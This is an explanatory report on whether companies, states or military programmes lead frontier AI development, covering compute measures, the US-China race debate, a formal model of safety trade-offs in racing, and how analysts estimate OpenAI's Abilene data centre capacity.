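# Who leads frontier AI development: companies, states or military programmes

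## What frontier AI is and what it means to lead it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write software, work through a physics problem, draft a contract or operate a computer, whereas most earlier AI systems did only one job, such as playing chess or reading handwritten postcodes. A model at the frontier in January may be ordinary by December, so an organisation counts as a frontier developer only while it keeps training models at or near the leading level.

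In December 2026, the organisations at the frontier are companies. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, offer the strongest models that the public can use. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are some months behind. No known government or military model is at the frontier. But governments still fund research, buy AI services, restrict chip sales and sometimes press companies to hold work back, so who leads depends on more than who has the best models.

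### How developers build a model, and what they need

The models at the frontier are large language models. Each consists of a huge set of numbers, called parameters, that determine its response to a given input. Training sets these numbers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, distinguishes two stages of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). In pretraining, the model guesses the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, and a program adjusts the parameters after each batch of guesses to make the next ones slightly better. Engineers call the remaining error the loss; a lower loss means that the model has learned more of the patterns in the text. Reinforcement learning then turns the model, which can so far do little more than continue a text, into a usable assistant. The model attempts tasks such as science problems or pieces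 of code, a grader scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Inference is running a trained model, whether to answer a user's question or to work for the developer's own programmers. A developer pays for a training run once but pays for inference every time anyone uses the model.

Training and inference both consume compute, the computing power of specialised AI chips. One such chip, Nvidia's H100, can perform about 2,000 trillion simple operations a second. A person doing one sum a second would need some 60 million years to match a single second of its work. Because companies use many makes of chip, the research group behind Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts them all into H100-equivalents, or H100e:

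H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

"8-bit" refers to fast, low-precision arithmetic that works well for AI. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e. Like horsepower for engines, H100e measures the capacity of chips but not how well they are used. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100e, after growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The total has risen since then, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped TPUs worth another 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

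The electricity that AI chips need is measured in gigawatts. One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, close to New York state's peak demand. Dividing that by the stock of chips gives roughly 1.7 kilowatts for each H100e. An H100 by itself draws less than half of that, and much of the rest goes to surrounding equipment, cooling and losses. Engineers therefore distinguish IT power, which the computers alone draw, from facility power, which the whole site draws, and a company that announces a "one-gigawatt" data centre may mean either.

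Few organisations can raise enough money to do all of this. Epoch AI estimates that computing power and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Researchers are the remaining input, and the hardest to count. They matter because the final training run can take relatively little compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, often far fewer. At their peak rate, 100,000 H100s, well under one per cent of the world's stock, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days. At the rates real training runs achieve, they would take a few weeks. A developer's compute also goes into serving users and running experiments,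 and researchers have to judge which experiments are worth running. Good choices can make up for a model's smaller size. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model that comes close to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. The division between researchers and compute is also blurring, as OpenAI's researchers now hand much of their work to AI coding agents. Epoch AI found that the value of their usage has recently doubled about every month.

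### Four senses of leading

The most familiar sense of leading is having the best public model. Rankings here rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine of them into an Intelligence Index, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. It keeps the questions or answers private for 60 per cent of the index so that developers cannot train on them. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first among 74 models, with a score of 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on its release (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), and Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

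Which of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ranks first depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, where they expect the strongest models to matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they judged it bad at software engineering. A lead of a few points on one index is weak evidence that any single company leads. The evidence that these three companies hold the top places is much stronger, and it agrees with the commentator Mehran Gul (2026), who argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the frontier is largely a contest among them.

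Open-weight models trail closed ones by months on at least two measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that as of 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January.

Public rankings leave out models that developers have finished but not released, so a company can lead with an unreleased model without outsiders noticing. Developers hold models back for safety testing, because they cost too much to serve, or because they are more useful inside the company. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its staff were using a "Model 2", somewhat more capable than its strongest announced model, Mythos 5, for programming, data generation and research. It had no plans to release the model, according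 to Crónica Viva's *Anthropic usa a nivel interno un modelo desconocido superior a Mythos 5* (2026). On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models, including an unreleased one from that month. Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's figures. 机器之心 reports that his charts contain three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2 on a broad measure of capability.

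So a public score shows only the minimum a company's best model can do, and how the companies rank on their unreleased models is unknown. Comparing their loss curves would not reveal the ranking, because loss measures only pretraining and misses whatever reinforcement learning adds. Outside inspection has limits too. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR had deep access to Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". It proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee their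 AI agents and how they allocate compute. Those figures would help, but for now each company decides whether to publish them.

Another way to lead is to have the most compute, though the companies that own compute are often not the ones that use it. The largest owners are hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon that run very large data centres and rent out much of the capacity. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute. A large part of Google's own compute is unavailable to its laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other products. The owner of the most chips therefore does not necessarily have the best model.

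The last sense of leading is the power to decide what gets built and who may use it. Companies exercise this power daily. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it. Organisations that want to use Mythos must apply to Anthropic for approval. Others hold a share of this power without building models. A cloud company can decline to renew a lease, a government can forbid a sale, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

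In the autumn of 2026, no single company led in all four senses. On 27 October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index with 58 points. A day later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook it with 59, although Artificial Analysis noted in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) that Google had so far opened the model only to selected users. Twelve days after that, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, which now scores 65. Anthropic almost certainly already had that model, or something close to it, when Google took first place, so it probably had the more capable model that week, though Google may also have had better models in reserve. Anthropic trained its models largely on chips owned by cloud companies, including Google. Each developer decided who could use its strongest system.

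### Company, state or military: four questions

The words "company", "state" and "military" need the same care, because they describe kinds of effort and one organisation can take part in several. These kinds of effort can be distinguished by asking four questions.

| | Company effort | State programme | Military programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Investors, lenders and customers | Taxpayers, through a civilian budget | Taxpayers, through a defence budget |
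| Who owns the hardware? | The company, or a firm that rents it out | A ministry, a public laboratory or their contractor | The armed forces or their contractor |
| Who directs the research? | The company's managers and scientists | Officials, or scientists whom they appoint | Defence officials and commanders |
| Who can stop it? | Managers, the board and major funders; a government only through law or pressure | The government or the legislature | The defence ministry, the government or the legislature |

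Real cases often fit more than one column. An army that buys access to a company's model pays some of the company's costs, but the company still directs the research. A Chinese developer may raise private money and compete fiercely with domestic rivals while the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Adam Segal has "little question" that the party is in command. Money is usually the easiest of the four to trace, and the power to stop a project is the hardest because it may not be visible until somebody uses it.

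Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. Universities produced one alone and five with companies, and two came from elsewhere. The count uses a database of models that Epoch AI's staff select by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or frequent citation. "Notable" is therefore a broader category than "frontier", and an organisation's number of entries is a poor guide to its rank. OpenAI, for example, had 19 in 2025 and Anthropic only 7. The leading organisations in the Stanford charts are companies, universities and nonprofits, with no government department or armed force among them.

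A secret programme would not appear in such a database. It would still need many thousands of advanced chips, a large and steady supply of electricity, and specialists whose former colleagues would notice their absence. Those needs make a hidden government model at the frontier unlikely, though not impossible.

### How the lead passed from states to companies

Governments once set the direction of computing research. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, which brought engineers from the country's electronics firms into a central institute in Tokyo to build parallel computers for logical reasoning. The United States responded in part through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which spent about a billion dollars from 1983 to 1993 on a programme called Strategic Computing. The programme aimed to build a driverless vehicle for the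 army, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a battle-management system for the navy. Universities and contractors did most of the work, but the Pentagon funded it, chose the goals and could end it. In the late 1980s DARPA's managers cut its AI research sharply. Neither the Japanese nor the American programme produced the general machine intelligence its planners had hoped for, and cheap ordinary computers overtook much of the specialised hardware of the period.

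The approach that later succeeded, training neural networks on very large amounts of data, suited companies better. They had text and images from the web, data centres built for search and shopping, and revenue to pay for more. Nvidia's chips had a mass market in video games long before AI researchers wanted them. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two of these chips to train a network that beat every rival at recognising images, and Google hired them within months. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind large language models. Each advance after that cost more than the last, and universities and public laboratories could not afford to keep up.

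Public money had paid for much of the groundwork. Segal points out that it drove the discoveries behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. By contrast, he notes, federal spending on nondefence AI research was about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because it leaves out defence research and much private investment goes into things other than research. Even so, Anthropic alone spent about three times that federal sum on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

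## The race as governments, companies and critics describe it

Companies build the leading models, but politicians usually describe AI as a race between the United States and China. Other observers see a race among a handful of companies, and some see no race because they see no finish line. These descriptions affect policy, because a government that thinks it is racing a foreign state hesitates to slow its own companies down. If it thinks its companies are racing each other, it can apply the same rule to all of them.

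People who name a finish line usually name artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Some name a later one, superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person. For states, the prize would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a contest needs a definite goal of this kind to count as a race. Competition between countries over economic output, for example, has no such goal and so is not a "GDP race".

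### Three descriptions

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". The plan begins by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares the contest to the space race (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). In an epigraph, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan contains only three substantive references to China, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI’s Great Power Paradox*, but few readers could have doubted that China was the main competitor.

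Companies had encouraged this view in their submissions to the plan that March. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote more mildly of a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". In 2017 China's State Council had set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, the same year OpenAI named.

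More recent Chinese documents focus on using AI throughout the economy. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national AI strategy, aims to bring AI into many industries and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing released in March 2026, mentions AGI only in a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". In the *People's Daily*, the state's main economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which are technologies a country can benefit from without being the first to develop them.

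In the second description, companies are the main competitors. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a few companies and the other between two superpowers, and says only money and physical limits restrain them. Others treat the race among companies as the only real one.

The third description is of several separate races. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) divides the competition into contests over the best models, computing infrastructure, whose technology and standards the world uses, and AI in robots, factories and weapons. The United States could win some of these and China others. American officials also define winning differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", a goal about market share. Pete Hegseth, the defence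 secretary, was talking about military AI when he said that "speed wins". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* circulated widely in Washington, was writing about a race to superintelligence. The three goals call for different policies. Selling chips to China may help with market share but make it harder to win the race to superintelligence.

### Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the state race is a fiction

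Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made the best-known case against the first description in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). His target was a strong form of the race story. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote two of its assumptions: AI can speed up AI research, and beyond some point the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers such a turning point plausible. What he denies is that two states are now racing towards it. Together with his later writing, the argument comes to five premises:

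1. A race to AGI between states needs at least two states that are trying to get there first.
2. China's government is not trying to.
3. American companies are trying to, and they compete mainly with each other.
4. The claim that China is racing comes almost entirely from American sources, many of which benefit from it.
5. If American leaders act on the claim, China may start racing in response.

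He concludes from the first three premises that the current race is between US-based companies. The last two are his reasons for calling the story dangerous as well as false.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. In an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the country's top leaders have not made it a national target. They found no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The Transformer article argues that a state that wanted to build AGI at scale would have to concentrate computing power, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to do so. These sources overlap, because the Transformer article's writer is also one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, but other specialists support the same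 reading. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals within about five years.

The evidence is good on declared policy but weaker on secret intentions. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) share Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion but qualify it, saying that China is not visibly racing to superintelligence "at any rate in public".

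The third premise is too narrow. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. Transformer counters that these companies spend a fraction of what American companies invest. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But the Chinese companies are competing despite having less money, so it is more accurate to describe a race among companies in which the Americans lead and several Chinese firms are chasing them.

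Rendall and colleagues quote the fourth premise in Ó hÉigeartaigh's words: the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That is a reason to check the story carefully, but it doesn't show that the story is false, since people with an interest in a claim are sometimes right. Ó hÉigeartaigh once gave the story more credit, writing with Cave in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric also reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's announcement of ambitious national goals.

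### The reply that state rivalry is real

Those who take the state race seriously have three replies. One is that states can compete in AI without aiming for AGI. Armies want better drones, targeting and cyberweapons whether or not AGI is near. By May 2026 Hegseth had ordered that AI be integrated into a range of military systems, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

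Another reply is that evidence of a Chinese push might come too late. Amadori and colleagues call the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower all others the "dominance doctrine". On this view, the first developer whose AI can do most AI research itself, even if only slightly ahead, will improve its systems faster than its rivals can, so its lead will keep growing. It can then use that lead to develop new weapons, defences against nuclear missiles, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate. A government that waited for its rival to announce a race would therefore be too late to win it. The same fear led a congressional commission to recommend in 2024 that the United States set up a national project to reach AGI.

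The last reply is that the two governments are already provoking each other. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which Washington restricts technology to preserve its lead and Beijing looks for leverage in return, possibly over Taiwan. Ó hÉigeartaigh could accept much of this, because he and Loke call some rivalry between the two countries inevitable and his fifth premise is a warning about escalation.

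Policy in 2026 offers evidence both for and against a race between the US and China. China's March Five-Year Plan included general AI but set no deadline, budget or central project that would suggest a race to build it. Trump was still declaring in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his administration had agreed the previous December to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second most powerful chip. Rendall and colleagues read the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently raced either. The sales would make little sense in a race to superintelligence, but some sense in a race for market share. AI was also on the agenda for Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in China on 14 May, according to Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War*. Such talks do not rule out a race, since rivals also negotiated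 during the Cold War.

The sides in this debate disagree less than their slogans suggest. The United States and China compete over chips, markets and weapons, but the evidence that both states are racing to AGI is much weaker. The clearest sign that this had changed would be a Chinese decision to pool the country's computing power under one programme.

### A model of racing

Why would a race be dangerous, whoever takes part? Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, gave a mathematical answer. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score finishes first:

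score = c − s

Precautions slow a team down, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, s. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

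In the next case, two teams know each other's capabilities. The stronger team leads by Δ, the difference between their values of c, and chooses safety s. The weaker team can respond in two ways.

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, in which case the follower gets 1 − e, so the follower can expect s(1 − e).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and can expect almost s − Δ.

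Overtaking pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore keeps first place only if its safety is no higher than Δ/e. It has no reason to be less careful than the race demands, because it wants its AI to work. It settles on

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1, the winner's safety is 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by dropping to just under 0.4, and it would get nothing if the leader succeeded. With enmity of 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, and the chance of disaster falls to 75 per cent. The follower now expects 0.15 whether it overtakes (0.25 − 0.1) or holds back (0.25 × 0.6), so it gains nothing by lowering its safety to overtake. If the lead were also 0.4, the leader could choose complete safety. These numbers are illustrations,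 not forecasts, because nobody can measure enmity or safety on these scales.

To see how the number of teams and their knowledge matter, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill counts for more than corner-cutting. Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into their formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
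|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk because they bring second place closer to first. With these numbers, the average lead falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. Information usually raises the risk too, because a leader that can see a close rival has a reason to cut safety. But when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, more teams make a disaster less likely, since the winner will probably be strong enough to be careful. And when skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only about themselves.

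### When the racers are states

The model treats both companies and states as teams, and greater enmity between teams raises the risk. The claim that states feel more enmity than companies is an inference, but a well-grounded one. A company that loses to a competitor may lose its customers and its investors' money, but its staff still live under the same laws. A government that expects a rival's AI to bring world domination could fear for its country's independence. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treats defeat as worse than catastrophe. That would be an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues exclude from their model. A government that expects AI to resemble electricity has much less to fear from coming second.

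States also have no authority above them. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams could agree to take more care, but they do not model a law. Their model can be extended to include one. Suppose again that the lead is 0.1 and enmity is 1, and that a single government requires both teams to keep safety at 0.8 or higher. Because the follower cannot go below 0.8, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of just under 0.9. The same team still wins, but the chance of disaster falls from 90 per cent to about 10 per cent.

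If the law binds only the leader, the follower wins with a safety level of just under 0.7. The chance of disaster is then about 30 per cent, far lower than with no law. But the government that passed the law loses the race to its rival, an outcome it values at zero. This extension doesn't prove that real regulation works the same way, but it does explain why a government might accept rules for a race among its own companies and refuse them in a race with another state. Between states, a treaty would take the place of the law, and Rendall and colleagues say a key issue is whether each side could verify the other's compliance.

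When security is at stake, the follower might attack the leader instead of trying to overtake it, a possibility the model leaves out. States have gone to war before because they feared a rival's growing power. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI, because policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They still expect a race to make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into war.

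Secrecy could make a race safer or more dangerous. In the model, teams that know less are usually safer when enmity is high, which would count in favour of secret programmes. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust. A state that cannot see its rival may also imagine the worst, though this is again an inference. If a leader's true lead is 0.5 but it believes the lead is 0.1, at enmity 1 it chooses a safety level of 0.1 when 0.5 would have been enough. The mistake raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 90 per cent. A false account of a race can therefore do damage even if the supposed rival is hardly trying.

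### The arguments for and against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, break the case for it into four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that some other country is racing or is likely to start. On these assumptions, they assign each country a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back.

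Katzke and Futerman (2024) reject that picture in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that the assumptions behind a race also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, rivals have a strong motive to attack before it is finished, and its owner would have to control something that powerful. If superintelligence would not give its owner that advantage, there is much less to win. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma. Suppose that the risks of war and lost control reduce the lone racer's payoff in the example above from 4 to 2. Each country then does best to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same, and it races only if that trust fails.

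Supporters of racing argue that researchers may need advanced models to learn how to control them. Aschenbrenner also argued that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it by spending time on safety when it mattered most. The formula min(1, Δ/e) supports part of his argument, since a larger lead does allow more care. But racing widens the lead only if the other side does not speed up too, and the leader must be willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would be willing, because the current administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions.

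Leads in AI have also been short. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Arbel and Tokson point out that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model four months later. The release of o1 alone had shown competitors that the approach worked. Followers can also train their models on a leader's outputs, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax conducted through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that chips are different, because rivals have failed for decades to copy the factories and practical know-how behind the machines that make the most advanced ones. A lead in hardware may therefore outlast any lead in models. Foreign Affairs estimates that American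 firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent.

The main exception would be AI that improves itself. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would produce a permanent lead, because extra computing power has so far brought diminishing returns, and because hardware and electricity would remain bottlenecks. The question is no longer remote, since AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. In the autumn of 2026, the top-ranked public model still changed within weeks. This is evidence against a runaway lead so far, although a developer could have one in unreleased models.

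Rendall and colleagues weigh the value of a lead against three dangers: the United States might lose the race it started, the race might lead to war, or people might lose control of the AI itself. They advise working on safety, both alone and with China, and not provoking a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing might be justified if the opponent were certain to race, but they consider that certainty implausible and add that each country's behaviour influences the other's. The case for racing thus depends heavily on China's intentions, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence matters most on that question.

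Having the best model first may also matter less than putting it to use. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they speed up an economy. A hospital or factory has to reorganise its work before a better model makes much difference. A country that is a few months behind in models but quicker to adopt them could therefore gain more, which is close to the reasoning behind China's AI+ Initiative. The argument is more convincing for the economy than for espionage or cyberattacks, where a small team can use a new capability without waiting for the rest of society.

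### Who gains from the race story

The race story has helped companies win contracts, avoid regulation and obtain public support. Transformer traces the pattern to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission to the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of every policy it proposed, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data.

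Defence firms benefit more directly. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned Congress about China's military spending on AI, and in January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The timing does not prove that his warnings won the contract, or that he did not believe them. A clearer case dates from 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

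Abiri argues that politicians gain as well, because the story gives them a simple account of a complicated subject and lets them present deregulation as patriotism. They also hear it mostly from the technology industry. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that the industry supplied the overwhelming majority of the 21 witnesses at six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024.

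Companies cite the race with China in support of opposite policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the United States must restrict chip sales to stay ahead of China, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them. Critics of the race have interests too. Chinese officials who call for global cooperation would benefit if Washington relaxed its controls. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for think tanks and fellowships that shaped the Biden administration's ideas about a race to AGI.

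## OpenAI's data centre at Abilene: how a building site is turned into an estimate

Outsiders can check some claims about AI by watching what companies build. A data centre for frontier AI needs local permits, a large electricity supply and, usually, cooling equipment too big to hide indoors. Analysts have used such evidence to estimate the computing power of OpenAI's flagship site at Abilene, Texas, building by building. President Trump announced the project the site belongs to, and private firms financed it.

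### Who builds, finances and uses the site

Crusoe, an American data centre developer, began construction in June 2024, seven months before the White House took any public part. That October Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture with Blue Owl, an asset manager, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, an investment firm, for the first phase of two buildings. JPMorgan Chase arranged a $2.3 billion construction loan, and a single large cloud company took a long lease on the whole project, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025). The law firm did not name the tenant, but the description fits Oracle, which owns the chips there today.

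On 21 January 2025 Trump presented Stargate in the White House's Roosevelt Room with OpenAI's Sam Altman, SoftBank's Masayoshi Son and Oracle's Larry Ellison (Nolan, 2025, *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?*). The new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, as the initial shareholders. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. No American public body was among the funders, although the announcement promised "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". The White House setting misled even Kirkland & Ellis, a law firm that had advised Blue Owl on the deal, into calling Stargate a "federal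 government initiative".

Ellison said at the ceremony that SoftBank and Oracle were already building ten data centres at Abilene and that ten more would follow, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle Launch $500B JV For AI Infrastructure Investment*. But by its own dates, the builder, Crusoe, had only two buildings under construction that day and did not start the next six until March (Crusoe, 2025). Those six took the joint venture to $15 billion. Lenders led by JPMorgan provided $7.1 billion for them, according to CommercialSearch's *Blue Owl JV Lands $7.1B for Data Center Project*.

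Eight buildings now stand on the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates their IT power at 824 megawatts (MW), their compute at 1,019,000 H100e and their cost at $31.2 billion. Oracle has confirmed delivery of only six. Abilene was the only one of Stargate's seven American sites in operation when Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reviewed them in April.

The four questions have fairly clear answers here.

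- **Who pays?** The joint venture's investors and lenders paid for the buildings, and Oracle for the chips. OpenAI rents the computing power with money from its own customers and investors.
- **Who owns the hardware?** Oracle does.
- **Who directs the research?** OpenAI's managers and scientists do.
- **Who can stop it?** OpenAI can change its plans, and it has. It meant to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts (GW), then moved that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW. Lenders can refuse to finance further construction, and local governments can block it. Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has another site, has banned future data centres.

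Abilene is therefore a company effort, with a president's political support and some foreign state money in the parent project.

### Finding a site and reading the images

Analysts first find a data centre through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and commercial databases, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Sometimes they find one while looking for another, as when a search for part of Meta's Prometheus project in Ohio also turned up new Amazon and Microsoft sites. When they know only the county, they look for freshly cleared land in satellite images. They found an Amazon data centre in Madison County, Mississippi, this way, and confirmed it by comparing its buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana.

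From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. Three features together give it away:

- **Cooling units** are boxes with fans on top, usually beside the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators** are long, narrow boxes without large fans, standing in rows along the walls.
- **A substation**, which connects the site to the grid, is usually a grey yard full of metal frames and cables. In China and in very hot countries it may be indoors.

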